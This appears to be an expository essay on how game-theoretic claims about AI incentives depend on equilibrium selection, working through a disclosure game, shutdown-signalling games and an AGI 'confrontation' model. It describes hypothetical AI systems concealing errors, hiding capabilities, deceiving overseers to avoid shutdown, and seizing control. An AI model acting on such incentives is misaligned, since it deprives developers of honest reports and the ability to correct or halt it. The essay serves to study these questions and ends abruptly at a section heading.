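# Multiple Equilibria and Incentive Claims: How Conclusions Depend on Equilibrium Selection

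## Games, equilibria and an example of an AI that may conceal its errors

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant would gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Economists and biologists use equilibria to explain and predict behaviour. AI safety researchers use them more narrowly, to work out whether an AI system would gain by deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or resisting shutdown.

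Many games have several equilibria, and an action that benefits a player in one can harm that player in another. A claim such as "the AI has an incentive to deceive its developer" is therefore incomplete, because its truth depends on what the developer is doing, and the game's rules and payoffs do not settle that. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gave the general definition of equilibrium and compared it with the older theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-person zero-sum game, any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, so it hardly matters which one they reach. Nash noted that the payoffs can differ in other games.

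### The disclosure game

A formal game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The disclosure game has two players, an AI and its developer. The AI makes errors, and the developer learns of some of them only if the AI reports them. The AI can Disclose its errors or Conceal them. The developer can Repair, which means keeping the AI in service and correcting any known errors, or Restrict, which means cutting the AI's permissions and taking work away from it. Each player chooses a policy without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

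| | Developer repairs | Developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| AI conceals | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs have a simple interpretation. If the AI discloses its errors and the developer repairs them, the errors disappear and a useful system stays in use. If the AI discloses and the developer restricts it, the AI has given the developer grounds for the restriction and gets nothing in return, while the developer learns about the errors and is protected from them but loses much of the system's usefulness. If the AI conceals its errors and the developer chooses repair, the AI keeps its position and its errors, and the developer relies on a faulty system, believing it is sound. If the AI conceals and the developer restricts, the errors stay hidden but do limited damage.

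The payoffs are illustrative, not measured, and fairly small changes to them would produce a different game. A payoff only represents how a player ranks the outcomes and, when outcomes involve chance, how strongly the player prefers some to others. For an AI, it might stand for the quantity that training rewards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* states explicitly that payoffs cannot be compared between players, so the fact that both players get 4 from disclosure and repair does not mean that they benefit equally.

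*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, recommends starting with a similarly small set-up of one human stakeholder and one relatively transparent AI system, and asking which equilibrium behaviours can arise. It also points out that this approach is limited because classical game theory does not assume that one player can inspect another, whereas developers can often read a system's source code or run simulations of it. The disclosure game leaves out such inspection.

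### Solving the game

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. If the developer repairs, the AI gets 4 by disclosing and 3 by concealing, so its best response is Disclose. If the developer restricts, the AI gets 0 by disclosing and 2 by concealing, so its best response is Conceal. The developer's best response is to repair if the AI discloses (4 rather than 3) and to restrict if the AI conceals (2 rather than 0).

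A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Disclose/Repair and Conceal/Restrict are both Nash equilibria. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an "announcement test" for checking this, which asks whether any player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same time. At Disclose/Restrict both would, because the AI could get 2 instead of 0 by concealing and the developer could get 4 instead of 3 by repairing. At Conceal/Repair both would also want to switch, because the AI would gain 1 by disclosing and the developer would gain 2 by restricting.

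Both equilibria are also strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. The deviating player's payoff falls by 1 from Disclose/Repair and by 2 from Conceal/Restrict, whichever player it is.

There is also a third, less obvious equilibrium, which involves mixed strategies. A pure strategy names a single action, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. He also derived a condition that makes such equilibria easy to find: every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best response. An AI that sometimes discloses and sometimes conceals in equilibrium must therefore get the same expected payoff from either action.

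Let q be the probability that the developer repairs. Disclosing gives the AI 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 4q. Concealing gives it 3 with probability q and 2 with probability 1 − q. The two are equal when

4q = 3q + 2(1 − q).

The right-hand side simplifies to q + 2, so 3q = 2 and q = 2/3. The AI's indifference thus determines the developer's probability of choosing Repair. The developer's payoffs have the same structure, so the developer is indifferent when the AI discloses with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, the two players choose independently with these probabilities. Their choices fail to match in 4/9 of cases, and each player's expected payoff is 8/3, or about 2.67, which is better than at Conceal/Restrict and much worse than at Disclose/Repair.

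Holt and Roth describe two ways to interpret a mixed strategy. One is that a player literally randomises, as when an inspector audits at random. The other is that individuals in a population are randomly paired, and a certain proportion of them take each action. In this example, that would mean many AI systems, two-thirds of which disclose.

On either reading, the mixed equilibrium is not strict, and a small change in beliefs can upset it. If the AI believed that the developer repairs with probability 0.7, disclosing would be worth 2.8 and concealing 2.7. At 0.6, disclosing would be worth 2.4 and concealing 2.6. The number 2/3 is therefore more useful as a belief threshold, which is the probability of the other player's action at which one's own best action changes. The AI does better to disclose if it thinks the chance of repair is above 2/3, and to conceal if it thinks the chance is lower.

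### What the AI gains by concealing

An incentive claim is a statement that a player gains by some action or policy, given what the other players do. In the disclosure game, the AI's gain from disclosing rather than concealing is 4q − (q + 2), or 3q − 2. The AI gains 1 by disclosing in the Disclose/Repair equilibrium, where q is 1, and gains 2 by concealing in the Conceal/Restrict equilibrium, where q is 0. In the mixed equilibrium, it gains nothing either way. The game alone therefore doesn't determine whether "the AI has an incentive to conceal" is true. The answer also depends on what the developer does, or what the AI expects the developer to do, and more than one assumption about this is possible.

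Sometimes the players' payoffs determine the response on which an incentive claim depends. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a game in which an AI may or may not be highly capable, and may or may not be aligned with human interests. A highly capable AI can hide its capability, though doing so reduces its payoff. Humans lose on average by letting a highly capable AI continue, so they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Such an AI therefore gets 0 if it shows its capability and a positive expected payoff if it hides it, even if it is aligned. The proof shows that this incentive depends on the human response, since hiding would only reduce the AI's payoff if humans let every AI continue. But once humans know an AI is highly capable, halting it is their best response given their own payoffs. In the disclosure game, by contrast, the developer's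 payoffs favor repair against one AI and restriction against another.

Other models treat the human response as a fixed number, which makes it easier to overlook. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that earns a reward r in each period until humans shut it down, which happens with probability p per period. It can instead seize control at once, for a one-time cost C, and run undisturbed. Saklakov defines the "confrontation incentive" as the value of seizing control minus the value of staying cooperative. With a discount factor of 0.99 (a reward one period later counts for 99% as much) and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 times r and seizing control is worth 99 times r minus C, so the incentive is positive unless C exceeds roughly 49 times r. If p is zero, cooperating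 is worth 100 times r, and seizing control is worse whatever the cost. If C is 10 times r, the incentive becomes positive once the shutdown probability exceeds about 1 in 800 per period.

That figure is a belief threshold much like the 2/3 above. Saklakov acknowledges that p, the shutdown probability, could come from an explicit human policy but treats it as a parameter. This fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls "parametric" action, which is action on a passive world, such as kicking a rock down a hill. The entry contrasts it with action on someone who anticipates it, such as kicking a person down the same hill. But p depends on people who may be watching the AGI and adjusting. Saklakov considers the humans' side in a separate theorem, under which a peaceful equilibrium can exist only if the confrontation incentive is negative. Yet by the model's formula,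 the incentive is more likely to be negative when humans seldom shut the system down. The AGI's and the humans' reasons for peace therefore depend on each other, so one should expect a second, hostile equilibrium.

Multiple equilibria also arise in games more complex than those with four cells. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a user who delegates tasks to an AI agent and must decide how far to rely on the agent's high or low reports. The model is much richer than the disclosure game, with easy and hard tasks and honest and strategic agents. It has an equilibrium of conditional trust and, in some cases, other equilibria that are strictly worse for both the agent and the user.

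### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes

The disclosure game is a stag hunt, a type of game named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) gives the two-person version payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. There are two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Hunting stag together is better for both, but hunting hare is safer, so a rational hunter's choice depends on what he expects the other to do. With these payoffs, he should hunt stag only if he is at least 75% sure that his partner will too.

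Disclose and Repair correspond to hunting stag, and Conceal and Restrict to hunting hare. In Skyrms's basic version, a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does, whereas an AI that conceals gets 3 if the developer repairs and 2 if the developer restricts. But Skyrms notes that a hare hunter might do a little better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares, and he still counts such games as stag hunts if the effect is small. Some writers prefer the name "assurance game" for the stag hunt.

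How small the effect must be is easy to see by varying one number. Write x for the AI's payoff when it conceals and the developer repairs, which has been 3 so far. The belief threshold becomes 2/(6 − x). At x = 3.5 the AI must be 80% sure of repair before it discloses, and as x approaches 4 the required confidence approaches certainty. Beyond 4 no belief is enough. Suppose x is 5, and suppose the developer likewise gets 5 by restricting an AI that discloses:

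| | Developer repairs | Developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| AI conceals | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI now gets more from concealing than from disclosing, both when the developer repairs (5 against 4) and when the developer restricts (2 against 0), which makes Conceal its dominant strategy. Restrict is likewise dominant for the developer, so Conceal/Restrict is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer Disclose/Repair. The claim that "the AI has an incentive to conceal" is therefore true of the game itself, whatever the developer does.

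Still, players may not follow a dominant strategy even though they have an incentive to. Holt and Roth trace the prisoner's dilemma to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that equilibrium might predict play badly. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, later added the story of the two prisoners. Players have often cooperated to some extent in that experiment and in many since.

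Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes relations between humans and advanced AI. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law humans and misaligned AGIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, with a single equilibrium in which each side tries to disempower or destroy the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell a proposal to model the relationship as an assurance game. If Salib and Goldstein have the payoffs right, each side has an incentive to attack whatever it expects the other to do, whereas in an assurance game that incentive depends on what it expects.

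The second of these works adds that a game with one turn each is too simple for the purpose, and repetition does change the equilibria. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and he allows only two strategies: always defect, or "Trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then retaliates. Over the whole game, two Trigger players get 7.5 each on average, and two constant defectors get 5 each. When a defector meets a Trigger player, the defector gets 7 and the Trigger player 4. Trigger is now the best response to Trigger, and defection is still the best response to defection, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt. A player should choose Trigger only if the chance of meeting another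 Trigger player is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the disclosure game.

Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future dealings changes the problem of cooperation without solving it. This matters for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights to make contracts and hold property, so that repeated trade makes peace more valuable than conflict. They argue that this would lead to a peaceful equilibrium. But if the reform works as repetition does in Skyrms's example, mutual attack could also remain an equilibrium.

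The players in a stag hunt agree about which equilibrium is better, but those in the battle of the sexes disagree. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa illustrated this game in 1957 with a couple who want to spend the evening together, although one prefers a prize fight and the other the ballet. Going together to either event is an equilibrium because neither person wants to go alone. The disclosure game would contain the same conflict if the AI's payoff from Conceal/Restrict rose from 2 to 5, for example because restricted systems escaped retraining. Both pure equilibria would remain, but the AI would prefer concealment and restriction, while the developer would prefer disclosure and repair. The AI would need to be more than 5/6 sure of repair before disclosing.

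Nash included a game of this kind among the examples in his 1951 paper. The first player chooses *a* or *b* and the second chooses α or β. At (*a*, α) they get 1 and 2, at (*b*, β) they get 2 and 1, and at any mismatch one loses 1 and the other loses 4. He called the game "unsolvable", his term for games in which combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. The disclosure game is also unsolvable in this sense, because neither player would keep to the pair formed by Disclose from one equilibrium and Restrict from the other. Nash added that empirical tests of his example showed a tendency toward (*a*, α). A player who chooses *a* or α can lose at most 1, compared with 4 for *b* or β.

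## How to state an incentive claim when a game has several equilibria

No one can check the claim that "the AI has an incentive to conceal" until it includes a qualifying phrase. Any of five kinds of phrase will do, and the table applies each to the disclosure game.

| Form of the claim | "The AI has an incentive to conceal..." | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At a named equilibrium | at Conceal/Restrict | True: it gains 2 |
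| | at Disclose/Repair | False: it would lose 1 |
| In some equilibrium | in at least one equilibrium | True |
| In every equilibrium | in all the equilibria | False |
| In the equilibrium a stated rule selects | in the equilibrium that pays both players more | False |
| | in the equilibrium where deviating alone costs more | True |
| Under a stated belief about the others | if it thinks repair is 50% likely | True: it gains 0.5 |
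| | if it thinks repair is 90% likely | False: it would lose 0.7 |

The claim about some equilibrium is the weakest of these. It is enough for a warning, because it shows that concealment can be stable, but it does not show how likely concealment is. Certifying that the AI has no reason to conceal requires a much stronger claim, that there is no equilibrium in which it gains by concealing. That claim is also false in the disclosure game.

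In the mixed equilibrium, the AI is indifferent between concealing and disclosing, so if an incentive means a strict gain, it has no incentive to conceal. This is enough to disprove the claim that the AI has an incentive to conceal in every equilibrium, even without considering the Disclose/Repair equilibrium. A writer who means only the strict equilibria should say so.

An incentive can also hold in every equilibrium without holding under every belief. Suppose the developer's payoff from Disclose/Repair drops from 4 to 2. Restrict is now the developer's better choice whatever the AI does, and Conceal/Restrict is the only equilibrium, so the AI has an incentive to conceal in every equilibrium. But an AI that wrongly thinks repair is 90% likely still expects to gain 0.7 by disclosing. In equilibrium, players are right about each other, and a newly deployed system may not be. Only a dominant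 strategy, like Conceal in the prisoner's dilemma, is best under every belief.

Some claims in the AI literature fit these forms easily. Saklakov's confrontation incentive depends on a given probability of shutdown, so it is a claim under a stated belief. Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the first four forms coincide.

### Queries over a set of equilibria

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives these distinctions a formal basis. It starts from a multi-agent influence diagram, a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision marks something the player knows when deciding. If the other arrows run from causes to effects, the diagram is a causal game.

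They add a second layer of nodes to this. Each decision gets a node for its decision rule, the player's policy for turning what it observes into an action or a probability of each action. Each chance event and payoff gets a node for its parameters. Arrows between these nodes show what each player takes into account when choosing a policy. In the disclosure game, arrows run both ways between the AI's policy and the developer's, since each player's best policy depends on the other's. This loop makes several solutions possible.

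A rationality relation then specifies which decision rules a player might adopt, given the other policies and parameters. It is a relation rather than a function because a player may have several equally good choices. If the AI best-responds, the relation allows only Disclose when the chance of repair is 90%, but allows every AI policy when the chance is exactly 2/3. A policy profile, meaning one policy for each player, is a rational outcome if it satisfies all the relations at once. When every player best-responds and has a single decision to make, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. With other relations, an analyst can require a stricter kind of equilibrium or allow players to settle for a payoff within some small amount of the best.

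The policy profile is a free variable in any question about the game. "The AI gains by concealing" is therefore like "x is greater than 3", which is neither true nor false until x has a value or a quantifier. In the disclosure game, the AI's gain from concealing is 2 − 3q, where q is the developer's probability of repair, and q differs between profiles. Naming an equilibrium fixes q. Hammond and colleagues also let the analyst quantify over the rational outcomes, as in "the gain is positive in at least one" or "the gain is positive in all of them", or report bounds on the gain, which here are −1 and 2. Bounds are often the most useful because they show how much the choice of equilibrium could matter.

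The last two forms need extra input, either a selection rule or a stated belief. A selection rule narrows the set of rational outcomes. The analyst can state a belief as a probability distribution over the policies themselves, whether or not they form an equilibrium.

Earlier graphical methods for finding an agent's incentives covered only one agent making one decision. Hammond and colleagues propose extending them to several agents by asking whether an incentive is present in some or in all rational outcomes, but they leave this to future work.

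### The university and hiring example

Their running example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not which type the worker is. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

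| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Hires everyone without a degree; may do anything with graduates | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates, and non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Always goes | Hires all graduates, and non-graduates with probability at most 3/5 | 7/2 |

In the first equilibrium, a missing degree carries no information, and the firm hires workers without one because hiring a worker of unknown type gives it 0.5 on average, while rejecting one gives it −0.5. In the second, a hard-working worker expects 4 either way, because a degree gives 5 minus a cost of 1, and going without one gives a 4/5 chance of 5. One in three non-graduates is hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring them. In the third, even lazy workers get a degree, because 5 minus a cost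 of 2 is at least as good as a 3/5 chance of 5.

Suppose someone learns that the worker went to university and wants to know the worker's expected payoff. This rules out the first kind of equilibrium, in which nobody goes. In the second kind, only hard-working people go, and they get 4. In the third, everyone goes, and the average payoff is 7/2. The set of possible expected payoffs is therefore {7/2, 4}. "A worker who went to university expects at least 7/2" is true in every equilibrium consistent with the observation, whereas "expects 4" is true in only one kind. If the observer instead learns that the worker's policy is always to go, only the third kind remains, and the expected payoff is 7/2. A policy is more informative than a single action. Similarly, one honest report from an AI system is compatible with more equilibria than a known policy of honest reporting.

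### Changes the players know about and changes they do not

The answer changes again if someone intervenes in the game instead of observing it. Suppose an outsider forces the worker to go to university. If the hiring system's policy is already fixed, the worker's payoff depends on how that policy treats graduates. In the second and third kinds of equilibrium, the system hires them, and the worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 3/2, or 7/2. In the first kind, it may do anything with graduates, because none ever apply, so the worker could get anything from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only the endpoints, but every value between them is also possible. If the firm learns of the intervention before it chooses the hiring policy, it always hires graduates, and the worker gets 7/2.

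They call an intervention "pre-policy" if the players can adapt their policies to it and "post-policy" if they cannot. The distinction depends on what the players know, not on the order of moves in the game. In another of their examples, a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree carries no information about the worker, so the firm hires everyone and the worker's payoff is 17/4. Workers don't attend university at random like this in any equilibrium of the original game, so no one could have learned this payoff by observing that game and waiting for the policy to appear.

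The same distinction separates two easily confused claims about the disclosure game. The table shows the AI's payoff when an outsider fixes its action.

| | Developer unaware, at Disclose/Repair | Developer unaware, at the mixed equilibrium | Developer unaware, at Conceal/Restrict | Developer aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made to disclose | 4 | 8/3 | 0 | 4 |
| AI made to conceal | 3 | 8/3 | 2 | 2 |

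An ordinary incentive claim holds the developer's policy fixed, so it compares the two rows within one of the "unaware" columns. At Conceal/Restrict, the AI has an incentive to conceal. In the last column, the developer knows the AI's policy and responds to it, and the AI's payoff is 2 higher if it discloses, wherever the two players started. So an AI can gain by concealing even though it would also gain if the developer knew it was bound to disclose. The second claim doesn't depend on which equilibrium is selected, but it does require a credible way for the developer to know that the AI is bound to disclose.

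In practice, some players often know about a change while others don't. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, extends the framework to these cases. For instance, a worker might have a second job offer that the firm has not heard of, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it has not disclosed. Fox's algorithm applies the interventions in stages and fixes each player's policy at the stage where that player's knowledge ends. If a stage has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one uniformly at random. This is convenient for computation, but it is a selection rule that nothing in the game supports.

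A case study by Hammond and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on such a rule. They model a proposal by Britain's financial regulator to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. The model has two firms and a customer, and uses a stricter version of Nash equilibrium. In the original game, customers who are willing to shop around are indifferent between staying and switching, and the share of customers who switch is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on the equilibrium. After the ban, it is 0% or 43.2%. With equal weight on each equilibrium, the average falls from 36% to 21.6%, a drop of 14.4 percentage points, and they treat the regulator's prediction of less switching as confirmed. But comparing individual equilibria can give anything from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2, so the direction of the effect comes from the equal weights.

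The same model also gives a result that requires no weights. The customer's expected benefit is about £52 in every equilibrium before the ban and about £23 in every equilibrium after it. The regulator expected customers to gain from the ban, but in the model they lose whichever equilibrium the market is in.

### Why counterfactuals need a further rule

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. If the players could not have known of the change, they keep their policies, and all that remains is to work out which equilibria fit the evidence. Even this is easy to get wrong. Hammond and colleagues say that a worker who did not go to university would have got 7/2 by going, if the firm were unaware of the change. By their own list of equilibria, 7/2 is only the top of the range. In the second kind of equilibrium, two-thirds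 of non-graduates are lazy, so their average cost of going would be 5/3 and their average payoff 10/3. In the first kind, the payoff again ranges from −3/2 to 7/2.

If the players would have known of the change, they might have chosen different policies, and the changed game may also have several equilibria. The evidence concerns the equilibrium they actually played, so the analyst needs a rule for what it implies about the one they would have played. Hammond and colleagues describe two such rules. Under the "simplicity principle", the analyst recomputes every policy and does not use the actual equilibrium as a guide to the counterfactual one. Under the "closest possible world principle", the analyst keeps the policies that the change does not affect and recomputes the rest. Hammond and colleagues mostly use the simplicity principle, although they acknowledge that it can discard relevant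 information.

Suppose the AI and the developer are at Conceal/Restrict, and someone asks whether the AI would have disclosed if the developer had promised compensation for restricting an honest system. Let the promise raise the AI's payoff at Disclose/Restrict from 0 to 1. The AI's belief threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but Disclose/Repair and Conceal/Restrict both remain equilibria, so recomputing the equilibria doesn't settle the question. The AI would still have concealed if players stay in an equilibrium for as long as it exists, but it would have disclosed if the promise had moved the players to Disclose/Repair. Either assumption may be reasonable, but each depends on how the players formed their expectations, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

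### An incentive to deceive, defined at an equilibrium

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive within the same family of diagrams. Their definition always refers to a particular Nash equilibrium, and it builds up in three steps:

1. A player has an incentive to influence a variable if there is some policy, not a best response to the others' equilibrium policies, that would have made the variable come out differently once the others had best-responded to it.
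2. A sender has an incentive to signal a fact to a target if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision, but would have none, at any equilibrium, in a version of the game where the target observes the fact directly.
3. A sender has an incentive to deceive the target about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it and the target, on observing the fact, would have behaved differently.

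The definition does not mention beliefs or intentions, partly because attributing them to AI systems is contentious.

Their main example is a shutdown game. An AI is aligned or unaligned with human preferences, with equal probability, and knows which. It either helps humans or refuses. A human sees what it does, but not its type, and then leaves it running or shuts it down. The human gets 1 for running an aligned AI or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise. The AI gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if it does not. It also gets 1 for acting as its type prefers, which means helping if aligned and refusing if unaligned, and −1 for acting against its preference. Its total payoffs are:

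| | Human leaves it running | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI helps | 11 | −9 |
| Aligned AI refuses | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned AI helps | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned AI refuses | 11 | −9 |

Ward and colleagues analyse an equilibrium in which both types of AI help. The human leaves the AI running if it helps and shuts it down if it refuses. An unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and would get −9 by refusing. Since both types help, the human learns nothing from the help, is indifferent about shutdown, and has no reason to change policy.

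The payoffs also permit the reverse equilibrium, in which both types refuse, and the human leaves the AI running if it refuses and shuts it down if it helps. An aligned AI gets 9 by refusing and would get −9 by helping. For an unaligned AI, the corresponding payoffs are 11 and −11. The human again learns nothing and is indifferent.

The three steps give the same result in both equilibria. To test for influence, consider the honest policy of helping if aligned and refusing if unaligned. This policy is not a best response in either equilibrium, because following it would get one of the types shut down. If the human knew that the AI was following it, the human would shut down all the unaligned AIs and no others, but in both equilibria the human shuts down none. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human's decision. The second step is satisfied because the AI's conduct would make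 no difference to that decision if the human could observe the AI's type directly. The third is satisfied because the human would then shut down unaligned AIs instead of leaving them on.

So the incentive to deceive appears to exist in both equilibria, but the AI acts on it in opposite ways. In the first equilibrium, an unaligned AI hides by being helpful. In the second, it hides by refusing, which it would have preferred anyway, and the aligned AI acts against its preference. The claim "The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its alignment" is therefore true in both equilibria, but "The AI has an incentive to deceive the human by pretending to be helpful" is true only in the first. An overseer who looked for suspiciously helpful systems in the second would find none. Checking these two equilibria does not prove a claim about all of them, because the indifferent human could also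 randomise, which produces further equilibria close to each of these.

In the second equilibrium, the human shuts down helpful systems and keeps unhelpful ones, which is an odd prediction. Game theorists use refinements of equilibrium to remove cases like this. One refinement, the intuitive criterion, eliminates the second equilibrium because only an aligned AI could gain by switching to helping. Ward and colleagues mention that games of this kind often have many equilibria and leave refinements to future work. Any claim that relies on a refinement has the fourth form and should name the refinement.

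The influence test also differs from an ordinary incentive claim because it lets the human respond to the AI's alternative policy, so it works like an intervention that the human knows about. An ordinary claim holds the human's policy fixed. In that case, an unaligned AI loses 18 by refusing in the first equilibrium and 22 by helping in the second.

The other two examples produce claims of different strength. In one, an AI observes whether a diamond is in a vault and can either report this plainly or give coordinates too precise for a human to interpret. The training rewards only the precise answer, so in every equilibrium the AI gives it, and the incentive to deceive arises as a side effect. In the other, an AI that always wants to prevent a nuclear launch decides whether to pass on an intelligence report that neither it nor the human has read. The human wants to launch only if the report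 warns of an attack. If an attack is more likely than not, the AI passes the report on and has no incentive to deceive. If an attack is less likely than not, the AI withholds the report and has the incentive in every equilibrium. At exactly 50%, it has the incentive in some equilibria but not in others.

### From an incentive to deceive to deceiving

A year later, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defined deception itself rather than an incentive to deceive. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the sender does not believe it. The paper defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had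 it known the proposition was false. A sender intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured.

Under the new conditions, some cases of misleading no longer count as deception. A submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel does not deceive the crew that mishears it, and a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call in good faith does not deceive the player. The AI with the diamond also no longer deceives anyone, since it has no interest in what the human decides.

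Whether a player deceives depends on the equilibrium. The main example of Ward and colleagues is a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. They assess deception at one specified equilibrium, where both types defend and the opponent attacks only a defender who retreats. The weak defender deceives in this equilibrium because it would have retreated if it had been safe from attack.

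In the shutdown game, the intention condition separates the two equilibria that the earlier definition treated alike. When both types help, an unaligned AI deceives the human, because it helps only to stay on and would refuse if its survival were certain. When both types refuse, the result depends on what the test applies to. An unaligned AI would refuse in any case, so if the test applies to its own choice, it does not deceive the human, even though the human wrongly leaves it running. If the test applies to the policy for both types, the AI does deceive the human, because with survival certain it would have helped when aligned, so always refusing serves to influence the human. An analyst therefore has to specify both the equilibrium and whether the intention belongs to the AI as it turned out or to the policy it would have followed as either type.

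## Finding the equilibria and what can be concluded without choosing one

A claim about every equilibrium of a game is only as reliable as the list of equilibria behind it. In a small game, an analyst can compile the full list by hand, starting with the pure strategies. For each action of the developer, mark the AI's best payoff against it, and for each action of the AI, mark the developer's best payoff. A cell in which both payoffs carry a mark is an equilibrium. The disclosure game has two, shown here with the marks in bold:

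| | Developer repairs | Developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| AI conceals | 3, 0 | **2**, **2** |

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions played with positive probability. To find mixed equilibria, the analyst takes each possible pair of supports, looks for probabilities that give each player the same expected payoff from every action in their support, and then checks that no action outside it gives a higher payoff. Each player in the disclosure game has three possible supports (either action alone, or both), which makes nine pairs. Four of these are the cells of the table. Another four combine a pure strategy with a mixture, and none of these is an equilibrium, because each action has only one best response and a player facing it would not mix. The remaining pair, in which both players mix, gives the equilibrium with probabilities of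 2/3.

Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008) that checking every cell for pure equilibria is quick even when the table is large. But the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of actions. Two players with three actions each have 49 pairs of supports, and with ten actions each they have more than a million. Once the analyst has guessed the right pair, finding an equilibrium of a two-player game only requires solving linear equations and inequalities.

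### Equilibria that are easy to miss

The most common way to miss equilibria is to stop after marking the best responses, which finds no mixed equilibria. A theorem by Gul and colleagues, reported in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), helps to catch this. It applies to generic games, meaning games whose payoffs contain no special coincidences such as ties. A generic game with k pure equilibria, where k is at least 1, has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. Anyone who finds two pure equilibria and no others in such a game has therefore missed at least one, and three pure equilibria imply at least five in total. The true number can be much higher. If two players each get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, every non-empty set of actions has an equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly over that set. Three actions give seven equilibria, and ten give 1,023.

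Analysts also overlook continua of equilibria that differ only in how a player would respond to an action nobody takes. The hiring example contained one, since a firm that never meets a graduate "may do anything with graduates". The disclosure game has two if the developer can wait to see whether the AI reports any errors. The developer's strategy then consists of a probability a of repairing after a report and a probability b of repairing after silence. The AI gets 4a by disclosing and 2 + b by concealing.

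If the AI always discloses, the developer's best response to a report is to repair, so a is 1. The AI then gets 4, and it could get at most 3 by concealing, so this is an equilibrium for any value of b. If the AI always conceals, the developer's best response to silence is to restrict, so b is 0. The AI then gets 2, and it would get 4a by disclosing, so this is an equilibrium when a is at most 1/2. The AI can't mix in equilibrium. If it did, the developer would repair after every report and restrict after every silence, and the AI would strictly prefer to disclose.

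| Outcome | Developer's response to a report | Developer's response to silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses, developer repairs | Repairs | Anything |
| AI conceals, developer restricts | Repairs with probability at most 1/2 | Restricts |

The equilibria in the top row look the same to an observer but support different incentive claims. The AI would lose 2 − b by concealing, which is 2 if the developer would restrict a silent system and 1 if the developer would repair it anyway.

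The equilibria in the bottom row have a more serious weakness. They require the developer to restrict an AI that has reported its errors with probability at least one half, even though repairing it would give the developer a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Van Damme calls such threats incredible, and much of that survey concerns refinements that eliminate them. If the developer must respond optimally to a report as well as to silence, only one equilibrium remains, and in it the AI discloses its errors. The order of moves can therefore settle which equilibrium to select when the payoffs alone do not. This requires the developer to be able to interpret silence, which is harder when a system with no errors to report is also silent.

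### How repetition multiplies equilibria

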